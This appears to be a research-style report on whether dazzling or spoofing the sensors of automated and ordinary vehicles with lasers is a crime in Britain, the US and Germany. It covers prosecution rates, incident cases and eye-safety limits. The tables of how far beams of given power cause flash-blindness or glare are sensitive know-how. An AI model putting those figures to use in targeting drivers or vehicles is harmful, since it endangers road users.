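Section 55 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, in force since 1 January 2026, makes clear that sensors and software can be part of a vehicle's mechanism, which had been uncertain for years. "Mechanism" now includes any equipment designed to let or help something other than a person in the vehicle control its motion, along with the software and information stored in that equipment. A lidar on a self-driving car clearly qualifies. The change applies whether or not the government has authorised the vehicle, so it also protects cars in trials.

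It is less certain that shining a light is tampering. The 1988 Act does not define the word, but in *JS (A Child) v DPP* (2017) the High Court took it in its everyday sense, which is to interfere with something with no legal right to do so or in a way that damages it, and held that touching alone is not enough. A laser beam does not touch a lidar in the ordinary sense, but it can change how the lidar works far more than a hand on the casing would. The explanatory notes also support a wide reading, since they describe the amendment as a way to counter "any malicious interference with a self-driving vehicle".

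A defence lawyer would point out that tampering usually involves handling something, and that the other half of section 25 concerns climbing onto a vehicle. Spoofing is closer to tampering than dazzling is, because it puts false readings into the equipment's memory, and section 55 expressly protects stored information. No reported case appears to decide either point. The stakes are low because the maximum penalty is a £1,000 fine.

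### American laws that protect people and aircraft

Several American states passed laser laws after cheap pointers became common in the late 1990s, and most of these laws concern aiming at people. Illinois makes it an offence to aim a laser pointer at a police officer. Louisiana has a similar offence, which applies when the officer is on duty and likely to feel intimidated or be injured. Neither law protects a robotaxi or an ordinary motorist.

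In Florida, pointing a laser at "an individual operating a motor vehicle", vessel or aircraft is a felony. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or longer if someone is injured. The offence appears not to cover a vehicle driven by software, because software is not an individual. Florida does treat an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator whenever it is switched on, but that rule applies to the state's traffic chapter, and the laser offence is in the chapter on assault.

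California's law is broader because it includes passengers. It prohibits directing a laser pointer into a person's eyes, or into a moving vehicle, with intent to harass or annoy the occupants. It could apply to someone who aimed a laser into a moving driverless car to annoy a passenger, but not if the car was empty. The offence is minor, with a $50 fine the first time.

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly aim a laser pointer at an aircraft or its flight path, punishable by up to five years in prison (18 U.S.C. § 39A). The prosecution does not have to prove that the pilot saw the beam. A road traffic offence with the same structure would still apply when a vehicle had no driver, but it would also cover people whose beams affected nobody.

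### American laws that protect the vehicle

The most serious federal offence that might apply to a robotaxi is in section 33 of title 18. It prohibits wilfully damaging, disabling or tampering with a motor vehicle used in interstate commerce, and carries up to 20 years in prison. The accused must intend to endanger people on board or act with reckless disregard for human life. The vehicle can be empty, because the life at risk may be a pedestrian's. The section covers only vehicles that carry people or goods commercially, which includes robotaxis and driverless lorries but not private cars. Interstate commerce is easy to show for a lorry on a long route, but harder for a taxi that never leaves one city.

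A separate clause of section 33 covers anyone who, with the same intent, incapacitates a driver or lessens the driver's ability to do the job. Dazzling a bus driver fits that wording well. If there is no driver, the prosecution would have to show that aiming the laser disabled or tampered with the vehicle, which raises the same question as section 25 in Britain.

State offences also differ in whether they protect people or vehicles. Assault requires a person who suffers injury or, in many states, fears it, so it can cover harm to a passenger but not damage to a camera. Reckless endangerment also requires a person at risk, but that can be anyone on or near the road. Vandalism protects the vehicle itself and generally requires damage. California separately prohibits wilfully tampering with a vehicle without the owner's consent, an offence that may not require damage.

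In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with vandalism over four incidents involving Waymo robotaxis, according to SVDaily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025). He had allegedly broken a roof sensor, caved in a windscreen while a passenger was inside, and dived onto a bonnet and put a traffic cone over the car's sensors. Three of the counts alleged more than $400 of damage each. The fourth alleged less than $400, together with previous vandalism convictions, as CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* also reported. A cone blocks a sensor much as a bright light does, but the man had allegedly also thrown himself onto the car, so the charges do not show that blocking a sensor is enough for a vandalism charge.

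No federal or state offence appears to have been written specifically for dazzling or deceiving an automated vehicle's sensors, even among the laws of 2025 and 2026. Recent state laws have focused on the companies that make or operate the vehicles. For example, Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless services, and since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

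### Eggs in Denver

Waymo began carrying passengers in driverless cars in Denver in September 2026. By late November, police had linked one man to about 30 incidents in which he stopped his own car in front of a Waymo, often put cones around the Waymo to keep it from moving, and threw eggs at it. The Waymos remained intact, and at least one had a passenger inside.

Waymo authorised its investigators to pursue criminal charges over seven of the incidents. A deputy district attorney decided that no charges were appropriate and called it a civil matter, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. The district attorney's office's spokesman said, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed."

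Waymo disagreed. The eggs had done no permanent harm, but the company had taken each car out of service for professional cleaning, at a total cost of about $2,000 so far. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reported that the spokesman later confirmed his office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to stop the attacks. Stumpf wrote on 3 December, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, that the inquiry was still open.

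Other prosecutors might disagree with the decision, which is not a court ruling. English courts have treated water-soluble paint as damage, and egg on a lidar is at least as much trouble to remove. In Scotland, Waymo's lost income might support a charge of malicious mischief. Colorado has offences of throwing missiles at vehicles and of tampering with property to cause inconvenience or annoyance. Neither appears to require damage, and the spokesman's statement did not address them.

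Under the Denver view, briefly dazzling a camera would not be criminal damage either. The company might still lose an hour's fares, and it could sue for that money if it could identify the person holding the laser.

### Is deceiving a sensor computer misuse?

Someone who spoofs a self-driving car's lidar feeds false data to its computers. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, and four co-authors examined whether this is legally hacking. Three of the co-authors had taken part in experiments showing that a few stickers could make image recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, without anyone breaking into a computer. Calo and his co-authors argue that American hacking law, which dates from the 1980s, does not clearly include or exclude such tricks, and that this uncertainty could leave dangerous acts unpunished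 and discourage legitimate security research.

One part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. An attacker who aims a laser at a vehicle does not get into its computer or learn anything from it. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took a narrow view of what it means to exceed authorised access, which makes this part of the Act even less likely to apply.

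Another part, more promising for a prosecutor, punishes anyone who knowingly causes "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, so the computer doesn't have to break. In *Pulte Homes v Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court applied this part to a union that had allegedly swamped a company's phones and email. The court rejected a separate claim of unauthorised access, because the company had invited the public to call and write.

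A lidar also accepts light from any source, so the *Pulte* reasoning suggests that spoofing is not unauthorised access but may be a damaging transmission. A false echo arguably carries information, because it has the form of a genuine signal and represents an object at a certain distance. A steady beam that floods a camera carries no message and is difficult to call information, so spoofing fits the Act's wording better than dazzling does. No court appears to have applied the Act to either.

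A wide reading would have awkward results. If misleading a sensor with light counts as damaging a computer, wearing make-up designed to defeat a shop's face recognition might count too. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and three co-authors found that American courts disagreed about the Act's scope, so the same attack on a machine learning system might be legal in one part of the country and illegal in another. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading in *Van Buren*, and argued that this would improve security by giving researchers more freedom to look for weaknesses. The Court did choose a narrow reading, but the case concerned access and did not address the transmission offence.

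Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 looks easier to apply. Section 3 prohibits unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer or the reliability of its data. Recklessness is enough without intent if the person knows the act is unauthorised, and the impairment can be temporary. The Act does not require a transmission, so it could cover dazzling as well as spoofing. The maximum sentence under section 3 is ten years. A more serious offence, with a maximum of life imprisonment, applies if the act creates a significant risk of death or serious injury.

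A lidar is built to receive light, but that does not necessarily give everyone permission to shine a laser at it. The High Court rejected a comparable claim of permission in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), about a teenager who had sent his former employer some five million emails. The court held that a company with an email address consents to receiving ordinary messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a company that puts a lidar on the road accepts sunlight, headlamps and other cars' pulses, but not a beam meant to blind or mislead it.

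The Commissions dealt with lasers under section 22A rather than relying on this argument. A prosecutor would probably do the same where the danger was obvious, because a jury can understand danger to traffic more easily than the reliability of a point cloud. The 1990 Act would matter more where the car had stopped safely and section 22A was in doubt.

### Germany's offence of endangering road traffic

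Germany avoids most of these distinctions with a single offence. Section 315b of its Criminal Code punishes a person who impairs the safety of road traffic by destroying, damaging or removing vehicles or installations, by creating obstacles, or by a similar, equally dangerous intervention. The act must endanger another person's life or health, or someone else's property of significant value. The maximum sentence is normally five years, or ten if the offender meant to cause an accident.

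The phrase "similar, equally dangerous intervention" is broad enough to cover aiming a laser, and German police commonly investigate the dazzling of drivers under this section. The section can apply without a driver or any endangered person, because the endangered property can be the automated vehicle itself. Courts have set the threshold for significant value at about 750 euros, and the likely damage to a robotaxi in a crash would easily exceed that.

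The German offence has a stricter danger requirement than section 22A. German courts require a concrete danger, usually a near miss in which people escaped harm only by chance. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen harm. If a robotaxi detects that its camera has failed and pulls over without incident, the offence is not complete. An attempt is also punishable, but the prosecution must then prove that the accused intended to create the danger or at least accepted it.

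### Driver present or absent

The table lists the main offences for aiming a laser at a car on a public road. It leaves out offences that depend on injury to a person, such as assault and manslaughter.

| Jurisdiction | Somebody is driving | Nobody is driving |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2018 Act if the beam is likely to dazzle or distract the driver; section 22A if obviously dangerous | Section 22A if obviously dangerous; possibly tampering or computer misuse |
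| Scotland | 2018 Act; culpable and reckless conduct if the public is in danger | Culpable and reckless conduct if the public is in danger; possibly tampering, computer misuse, or malicious mischief if the owner loses money |
| United States, federal law | Section 33 for commercial vehicles, with intent to endanger or reckless disregard for life | Section 33, if a beam can disable or tamper with a vehicle; possibly computer fraud and abuse |
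| Florida | Felony of pointing a laser at a person operating a vehicle | Laser felony does not apply; culpable negligence if it exposes someone to injury; criminal mischief if there is damage |
| California | Minor offence if the aim is to annoy the occupants | The same minor offence, but only with passengers aboard; vandalism if there is damage; possibly vehicle tampering |
| Colorado | Reckless endangerment if someone is at serious risk | The same; criminal mischief if there is damage; possibly criminal tampering |
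| Germany | Section 315b if a person or valuable property is in concrete danger | The same, and the vehicle itself can be the property in danger |

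## How often are people who misuse lasers caught and punished?

In the United States, federal prosecutors have charged about one person for every 600 laser strikes that pilots reported. Aviation authorities collect these reports systematically, but nobody in Britain or the United States appears to do the same for cars. The only evidence of what happens to people who aim lasers at drivers therefore comes from individual cases.

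### Laser strikes on American aircraft

Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2025, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). That was 14% fewer than in 2024 and well below the 2023 peak of 13,304. Reports have continued to fall in 2026. In mid-September, Washenko's *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year* (2026) reported 4,470 strikes so far that year, and Engadget's *Why you should never point a laser pointer at any aircraft* later put the count at nearly 6,000.

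Figures for prosecutions are older, covering July 2016 to September 2020. *Aviation Safety* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI investigated 58 laser incidents in that period and federal prosecutors took 44 people to court. The FAA had told Congress of only four. If strikes were spread evenly over each year, the FAA's annual totals imply about 27,400 reports in those 51 months, or about one prosecution for every 620 reports. Since 2024, the FAA's quarterly reports to Congress have included figures from prosecutors.

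An earlier count found a higher arrest rate. *Laser/aircraft illumination statistics* reports that Cyrus Farivar, a writer for Ars Technica, found 17,725 reported strikes, 134 arrests and 80 convictions between 2005 and 2013. That is one arrest for every 132 reports and one conviction for every 222. Some of those arrested were minors whom prosecutors never formally charged.

The FAA can also fine people without a criminal trial. Its administrator said in September 2021 that the agency had issued more than $600,000 in fines since 2016, or about $15 for each strike reported in that time. The few people who end up in court can face severe sentences. GAO found prison terms of up to 51 months, and in 2026 a New York man received 18 months for aiming a laser at a Delta flight.

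### What the American figures leave out

The GAO's count covers only federal cases, although many states have their own offences. State prosecutions can fail even when the suspect confesses. KIRO 7's *WA law makes it ‘next to impossible’ to prosecute laser strikes* (2026) describes a man in Washington State who was acquitted after admitting that he had targeted a helicopter with a laser pointer. He told investigators he had been casually playing with the laser when he spotted the aircraft. Washington's offence requires proof that the person acted maliciously as well as knowingly, whereas the federal offence requires only knowledge.

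Some pilots do not report strikes, so the true chance of punishment per strike is lower than these ratios. But one person may be responsible for many reports, which would make the chance per offender higher than the chance per strike, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Changes in reporting also make it hard to tell whether the law deters anyone. Aiming a laser at an aircraft became a federal crime in 2012, yet reports rose from about 4,000 in 2014 to more than 7,000 in 2015. An FAA study attributed about half of that increase to pilots being more aware that they should report. Cheaper and stronger lasers probably account for some of the rest. The recent fall in reports is just as hard to interpret, because the FAA has run publicity campaigns and worked more closely with the police, and some pilots may now report only the more serious incidents.

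Penalties also cannot deter people who do not know about them. Police in Florida arrested a man who had aimed a laser at oncoming cars, including a police car, hours after buying it. He said he did not know that misusing a laser pointer was illegal.

### Britain has strike counts but few prosecution figures

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Laser attacks on aircraft* (2025) counts more than a thousand reports a year. The authority's database includes some attacks abroad. The authority does not hear of every attack, and its *Laser Attacks* (2024) warns that the real number may be significantly higher. An older survey of 810 pilots supports that warning. More than half had experienced a laser attack in the previous 12 months, and the pilots' union said the authority learned of fewer than two-thirds of incidents, according to Travel Weekly's *Balpa demands hand held lasers be classified as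 offensive weapons*.

There appears to be no published count of prosecutions under the Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018, so the current British prosecution rate cannot be calculated. Police record the offence, but Parallel Parliament's *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 Alert Sample* (2026) shows that the Home Office's counting rules place it in a group called "Other Notifiable Offences". This makes it hard to pick out from the crime totals. The Ministry of Justice gave Parliament yearly prosecution figures for an older aviation offence for 2010 to 2014, as Parallel Parliament records. In March 2016 an MP asked how many people the police had arrested for shining laser pens at drivers, train drivers and pilots, and the minister replied that the Home Office held no such data centrally, according to Parallel Parliament's *Transport* (2016).

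The only Scottish figure is old. The Sunday Post reported that police had referred five people to prosecutors in three years, and that two of the cases collapsed for lack of evidence.

Railways fall between aviation and roads in how often laser incidents are reported. British Transport Police recorded 578 laser incidents between April 2011 and November 2017, according to the House of Commons Library, or about 87 a year. The police count them because a single force covers the whole network and train drivers have an employer to report to. Dazzled motorists must decide for themselves whether to call the police.

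### Why some aircraft cases are solved

A crew looking down at night can sometimes see where a laser beam is coming from. Police and ambulance helicopters also carry cameras that can locate the source, and their crews can pass the position to officers on the ground. Richard Miller of Wiltshire and Bath Air Ambulance makes this point in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Dangerous laser attacks on air ambulance helicopters must stop* (2026), which records 94 attacks on emergency helicopters in 2025 and 35 in the first half of 2026. But helicopters accounted for only about a tenth of the American reports in 2020, and an airliner on final approach cannot circle back to look for the person responsible.

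Repeated attacks give investigators another chance to catch the offender. An FBI surveillance plane filmed a laser beam coming from an Arizona man's home and hitting F-35 fighters, and the case led to a 10-month sentence in 2026. The FAA has 25 agents who work with local police on areas where reports cluster.

A fast response also helps catch offenders. Maui Now's *US Attorney's Office and FBI crack down on aircraft laser incidents* (2026) reported on a man who lent a laser pointer to an associate, who aimed it into the cockpit of a federal aircraft. FBI agents stopped both men shortly afterwards. The owner claimed that the people responsible had already left, and he later pleaded guilty to being an accessory after the fact.

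Even in aviation, much of the evidence never reaches investigators. The FAA asks pilots to complete a questionnaire after each laser strike, but GAO found that the FAA received answers for only about 12% of 8,221 incidents over one year. The form was long and voluntary. FAA officials later said that some pilots were reluctant to admit that a laser had interfered with their duties.

### Lasers aimed at drivers

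The documented road cases range from a brief shock to a fatal crash, and the charges vary almost as widely.

| Place | What happened | Harm | Police action or charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Hill, California, 1998 | Witnesses said a driver shone a pointer into other cars while speeding at nearly 100 miles an hour | Four teenagers died in a five-car crash | Police detained a suspect and partly blamed the laser |
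| Interstate 5, US west coast, 2016 | A driver shone a green laser at the woman behind him, then into her mirror | She spun, his car hit hers, and a third driver hit a barrier | He drove away, and police appealed for help |
| Phelan, California | A driver overtook a slower car, braked and allegedly shone a laser into the other driver's eyes | She ran into the back of his car; no injuries | Brandishing a weapon |
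| Interstate 94, Michigan | A passenger in another car allegedly aimed at a state trooper who was driving | Headache and temporary vision problems | Assault with a dangerous weapon, and assaulting an officer |
| Interstate 75, Tennessee | A passenger aimed at cars and lorries | A near miss involving an 18-wheel lorry | Reckless endangerment, for both the passenger and his driver |
| Downers Grove, Illinois, 2013 | One driver allegedly aimed at another | Blurred vision in one eye | Disorderly conduct |
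| Carlisle, England, 2017 | Somebody aimed a green laser at an ambulance driver | Temporary blindness and pain; no lasting damage | No arrest reported at the time |

Records since the late 1990s show only a handful of crashes with a clear link to a laser. Even in the Morgan Hill case, the speed alone could explain the crash.

When police made an arrest, they usually had a vehicle to look for or had seen the beam themselves. In Tennessee, another motorist called the police, who stopped the car and obtained an admission. In Illinois, the victim called the police, who caught up with both cars and found laser packaging on the suspect's front seat. These cases probably overstate how often police find the culprit, because an arrest often makes an incident newsworthy.

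The police have much less evidence to follow when there is no vehicle to trace. In Mackay, Australia, a beam from somewhere beside the road dazzled three motorists, one of them a police officer. Patrols on foot and by car could not identify the address it came from. In an English town, a green laser forced a motorist to stop at a roundabout. Police began investigating the incident as causing danger to road users, the offence under section 22A of the Road Traffic Act, and had to appeal for witnesses.

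Dashcam footage is not necessarily enough to identify an offender. A driver in Regina, Canada, filmed a laser beam coming from an oncoming car but did not report it because he could not identify the car.

One Californian case illustrates that an arrest is more likely when someone aims a laser at an aircraft. Several motorists had called the highway patrol about a laser, but the man police arrested had also aimed at a sheriff's helicopter, and they held him on suspicion of the aircraft offence.

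### Evidence from a Waymo's own cameras

A robotaxi records its surroundings throughout a journey, so it can provide the police with video evidence that most dazzled drivers lack. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism against Waymo cars over three days in June 2024. The cars' cameras recorded every incident, as well as the events in a related case in which he allegedly stabbed a Waymo's tyres with a knife. He pleaded not guilty, and the court held him without bail.

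The man charged in August 2025 over a traffic cone, a broken sensor and a caved-in windscreen allegedly committed those acts while on release in other cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) does not mention video from the cars. Both announcements were made at the start of proceedings, so they show that police can identify suspects in such attacks, but not whether a court convicted either man.

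Both men allegedly walked up to the cars and touched them, which is when a vehicle's cameras are most useful. A person with a laser can be much farther away and may be in the dark. A camera that detects the beam will show roughly which direction it came from, but it may not show a face. Footage also cannot help if prosecutors think there was no crime, as in the Denver egg-throwing case.

### The record of attacks on automated vehicles

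There appears to be no confirmed case of a malicious laser attack on an automated vehicle in service. Recorded attacks involve knives, feet, traffic cones and eggs, which require no technical knowledge and have visible effects.

The lack of laser cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A beam that sweeps across a camera for half a second may cause a brief fault that looks like the effect of low sun or a dirty lens. If the vehicle's other sensors compensate, the journey continues and nobody has a reason to examine the recording. A passenger, if there is one, would notice only a change in the car's driving.

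An operator that recognised an attack might keep it private, since publicity could worry customers and encourage imitators. US federal reporting rules for automated vehicles centre on crashes, so a sensor fault that ends in a safe stop can go unreported.

Robotaxis are also still rare. They number in the thousands, while the United States has well over 250 million registered vehicles. Lasers have caused only a handful of documented crashes among all those vehicles in nearly three decades. Even if people aimed lasers at robotaxis several times as often as at other cars, there would probably be no recorded laser-caused robotaxi crash yet.

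## How much laser light is safe for the eye, and at what distance?

A 5-milliwatt green laser pointer can exceed the safety limit for the eye up to about 16 metres away. It can flash-blind someone at 80 metres and cause serious glare at 360 metres. A laser can therefore contribute to a crash from too far away to injure the driver's eyes.

### How laser light injures the eye

The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP, 2013), this makes the beam's irradiance about 100,000 times higher at the retina than at the front of the eye. Light that fills a pupil 7 millimetres wide is focused to a spot about a fiftieth of a millimetre across.

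The cells that detect light absorb less than 15% of it. Most of the rest heats a pigmented layer behind them, and in exposures of up to 10 seconds the usual injury is a burn. Pulses shorter than a few millionths of a second instead cause damage by heating grains of pigment so fast that microscopic bubbles form around them. Stronger pulses can tear the retina and make it bleed. Blue light can also cause chemical damage in exposures longer than 10 seconds.

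A bright visible beam makes people blink and look away. Safety standards assume that this aversion response ends an accidental exposure within a quarter of a second. Near-infrared light triggers no such response, so ICNIRP assumes an exposure of 10 seconds. ICNIRP considers a longer exposure unlikely because the eye is always moving, which shifts the light to other parts of the retina.

At 1,550 nanometres, water in the front of the eye absorbs the beam before it can focus, so the main danger is a burn to the cornea, the clear front surface. ICNIRP expects an irradiance of about 1,000 watts per square metre to make the cornea feel hot within a second or two, making the person blink and turn away. It wants more research on this response before anyone relaxes the safety rules, although infrared lasers very rarely injure corneas in workplaces.

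### The maximum permissible exposure

The maximum permissible exposure (MPE) is the highest irradiance or energy per area that safety standards allow to reach the eye, for a given wavelength and duration. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) recommends the values, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopts them in IEC 60825-1, its standard for laser products (Schulmeister, 2017, *The new edition of the international laser product safety standard IEC 60825-1*). The American standard for laser users, ANSI Z136.1, uses the same injury data and differs only in some cases.

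For visible light and exposures between 5 millionths of a second and 10 seconds, ICNIRP's limit for a narrow beam is:

H = 18 × t^0.75

H is the energy per area in joules per square metre, and t is the exposure time in seconds. For a quarter of a second, the limit is 6.4 joules per square metre, or an irradiance of about 25.5 watts per square metre. The standards average the irradiance over an opening 7 millimetres wide, the size of a fully open pupil, so the limit is equivalent to 1 milliwatt entering the eye.

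The retina's pigment absorbs less infrared light, so the limit rises with wavelength. For exposures of 10 seconds or more at 905 nanometres, it is 10 watts per square metre multiplied by a correction factor:

C_A = 10^(0.002 × (λ − 700))

With the wavelength λ in nanometres, the factor is 2.57 and the limit is about 26 watts per square metre. This is almost the same as the limit for green light because two effects happen to nearly cancel. The retina tolerates more infrared, but the assumed infrared exposure lasts 40 times as long.

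| Wavelength | Exposure | MPE | Equivalent power | Tissue at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 532 nanometres (green) | 0.25 seconds | About 25 watts per square metre | 1 milliwatt through a 7 millimetre opening | Retina |
| 905 nanometres | 10 seconds | About 26 watts per square metre | 1 milliwatt through a 7 millimetre opening | Retina |
| 1,550 nanometres | 10 seconds | 1,000 watts per square metre | About 10 milliwatts through a 3.5 millimetre opening | Cornea |

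The American values are in the FAA's *Outdoor Laser Operations* (2022), which gives advice on using lasers outdoors near aircraft. It takes them from the 2014 edition of ANSI Z136.1, which a 2022 edition has since replaced. The values for quarter-second exposures match ICNIRP's at all three wavelengths, apart from rounding. The FAA uses that short exposure for infrared too, because an aircraft and a beam rarely stay lined up for longer. The same may be true of a fast-moving car, but a pedestrian waiting at a crossing can stay in the beam longer.

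Exceeding the MPE does not necessarily cause injury. Researchers estimate, mostly from animal experiments, the dose that causes visible damage in half of exposures, and ICNIRP then sets the limit below that dose by a margin that varies. The margin is a factor of about ten where researchers are unsure how small the spot on the retina was, as with a narrow beam. It can be as low as two where the data are better, and in a few cases it is about a hundred. Schulmeister, Sliney and Stuck (2018), who all worked on the limits, discuss the common belief that the factor is always ten.

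### Laser classes

IEC 60825-1 classifies laser products by how much light can reach a person. The third edition, from 2014, was still current in July 2026, according to the IEC's list of its laser standards (IEC, 2026). A draft of the next edition, BSI's *BS EN IEC 60825-1 Safety of laser products* (2026), appeared the same month.

The limits in the table are for continuous beams.

| Class | Power limit | Hazard |
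|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0.4 milliwatts for green light, 1 milliwatt at 905 nanometres, 10 milliwatts at 1,550 | Safe in reasonably foreseeable use |
| 1M | As Class 1 for the light that enters the naked eye; the whole beam can carry more | Can be hazardous through binoculars or a telescope |
| 2 | 1 milliwatt, visible light only | Safe for a brief accidental exposure, but not for staring |
| 2M | As Class 2 for the light that enters the naked eye; the whole beam can carry more | As Class 2, but can be hazardous through binoculars or a telescope |
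| 3R | 5 milliwatts for visible light; five times the Class 1 limit for infrared | Exceeds the MPE at close range; low risk of injury |
| 3B | 500 milliwatts | Direct exposure can injure the eye |
| 4 | No upper limit | Can injure eyes and skin; reflections can also be dangerous |

There is also a Class 1C, for devices that treat the skin while in contact with it.

A pointer that really emits 5 milliwatts exposes the eye to at most five times the maximum permissible exposure (MPE), even at point-blank range. If the MPE is one-tenth of the dose that would injure half of exposed eyes, a quarter-second exposure to this pointer delivers at most half that dose. A 100 milliwatt pointer can exceed the MPE a hundredfold, which would be ten times that dose.

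### Injuries from handheld lasers

Doctors' case reports fit that calculation. When they give the laser's power, it is usually far above 5 milliwatts. Most of the victims are children and teenagers who were playing with the laser.

- Ouacha and De Temmerman (2026), in *Holiday Souvenir Gone Wrong*, describe a girl of 13 who damaged the centre of her right retina with an uncertified 100 milliwatt green pointer, bought on holiday in Spain.
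- An 11-year-old boy injured both eyes with a pointer made for astronomy. Its power was probably between 50 and 100 milliwatts, according to Wójcik-Niklewska, Zdort and colleagues (2025), in *Bilateral Maculopathy After Self-Inflicted Laser Pointer Injury*.
- One handheld laser injured ten eyes of seven teenage boys in Norway. Faraj, Bathen and colleagues (2022), in *Retinal injuries in seven teenage boys from the same handheld laser*, report blind spots in the centre of their vision, some of them permanent.
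- A man of 40 shone a blue laser he had bought online through a window, and the glass reflected the beam into his eyes. A month later he could only count fingers with either eye, as Gregori, Cai and Moshiri (2024), in *Self-Inflicted Laser-Induced Retinopathy*, report.

Case reports cannot show how common such injuries are, because doctors tend to publish the striking ones. A hospital's own records are a better guide. *Incidence and long-term outcome of laser pointer maculopathy in children* covers the university eye centre in Freiburg, Germany, from 2007 to 2020. Doctors there suspected a laser pointer injury in 12 patients and confirmed it in eight, all aged between 6 and 16. Five of the eight injuries happened in 2019 or 2020, possibly because more powerful pointers were in circulation, but eight cases are too few to establish a trend.

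Some children override the aversion response by staring into the beam on purpose, so a safety limit that assumes a quarter-second exposure gives them little protection. *Retinal burns from laser pointers* describes the follow-up of four British children with burns in seven eyes and identifies behavioural problems as a risk factor.

None of these patients was a driver targeted from a distance. Keeping a beam on a moving person's pupil is much harder than looking into a handheld laser. The ambulance driver in Carlisle, for example, had no lasting damage.

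### The nominal ocular hazard distance

The nominal ocular hazard distance (NOHD) is the distance beyond which a beam's irradiance is below the MPE. It follows from how a beam spreads. If the beam starts with width a and has a divergence φ, its width at distance r is a + φr, and its irradiance is the power P divided by the area of the spot:

E = 4P / (π × (a + φr)²)

Setting E equal to the MPE and solving for r gives:

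NOHD = (1/φ) × (√(4P / (π × MPE)) − a)

Lengths are in metres, power is in watts and divergence is in radians. The FAA leaves out *a* for beams less than a centimetre wide, because it makes little difference at the distances that matter to aircraft. Leaving it out also errs on the side of safety.

For a green beam of 5 milliwatts with a divergence of 1 milliradian, the nominal ocular hazard distance (NOHD) is √(4 × 0.005 / (π × 25.5)) / 0.001, or about 16 metres. Accounting for a starting beam width of 2 millimetres reduces this to 14 metres. Ignoring the starting width, a 1-watt beam with the same divergence has an NOHD of about 224 metres. The distance grows with the square root of the power, so a laser 200 times as powerful has an NOHD only about 14 times as long. Halving the divergence doubles the distance.

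For a 10-second exposure, 1-watt infrared beams with the same divergence have nominal ocular hazard distances (NOHDs) of about 221 metres at 905 nanometres and 36 metres at 1,550 nanometres.

The result also depends on how the manufacturer measured the divergence. The FAA's formula puts the edge of the beam where the irradiance has fallen to 37% of its peak. Many data sheets put it farther out, at about 14%, which makes the same beam seem wider and its irradiance lower. The FAA corrects these divergence figures by multiplying them by 0.707. If the pointer's 1 milliradian came from such a data sheet, its NOHD would be 22 metres instead of 16.

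### Flash-blindness, glare and distraction

Beyond the NOHD, a visible beam can still keep someone from seeing. In the FAA's *Chapter 29. Outdoor Laser Operations*, a "visual interference level" is one that disrupts safety-critical tasks, normally with an irradiance below the MPE. The FAA sets three such levels to protect pilots:

- **Flash-blindness:** 1 watt per square metre. The person cannot see properly for a time after the light has gone.
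- **Glare:** 0.05 watts per square metre. The person cannot see past the light while it shines.
- **Distraction:** 0.0005 watts per square metre. The FAA does not expect a weaker beam to distract a pilot.

The distance for each level comes from the NOHD formula, with that level substituted for the MPE. The distances in the table are for a green beam with a divergence of 1 milliradian and do not account for losses in the air.

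| Power | Above the MPE | Flash-blindness | Glare | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 milliwatt (Class 2) | Nowhere, for 0.25 seconds | To 36 metres | To 160 metres | To 1.6 kilometres |
| 5 milliwatts (Class 3R) | To 16 metres | To 80 metres | To 360 metres | To 3.6 kilometres |
| 1 watt (Class 4) | To 224 metres | To 1.1 kilometres | To 5 kilometres | To 50 kilometres |

At 50 metres, the irradiance of the 5 milliwatt beam is about 2.5 watts per square metre. That is a tenth of the MPE, so a brief exposure should not harm the retina, but it is two and a half times the level for flash-blindness. A few seconds without sight can cause a crash. Even a Class 2 pointer, which is safe for the eye in a brief accidental exposure, could flash-blind a driver from across a wide road.

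Colour changes these distances considerably. The eye is most sensitive to green light, so the FAA lets operators reduce the power used in the calculation for other colours. It counts red light at 650 nanometres as about 11% of its actual power and blue light at 450 nanometres as about 4%. With this correction, a 5 milliwatt red beam can cause flash-blindness to 26 metres and glare to 117 metres. For a blue beam of the same power, the flash-blindness distance is about 16 metres, the same as its NOHD. A blue beam can therefore exceed the MPE without looking especially bright. However, the correction is for eyes adapted to daylight, and people are relatively more sensitive to blue at night.

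The three levels are for aircrew, and the FAA has no equivalent for drivers. For green light, the distraction level is about a third of a lux, slightly more than the light from a full moon. Light that dim probably matters less on a lit street full of headlamps than in a dark cockpit. Glare may matter more on a road, since a driver can be seconds from a pedestrian or another car. In either case, the windscreen makes glare worse by scattering the light until a pilot cannot avoid it, according to *NEVER aim laser pointers at aircraft*, a page for laser users.

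The FAA's visual levels do not apply to invisible beams, so the only limit on a person's exposure to an infrared laser is the one set to prevent injury.

### Why a lidar can be Class 1

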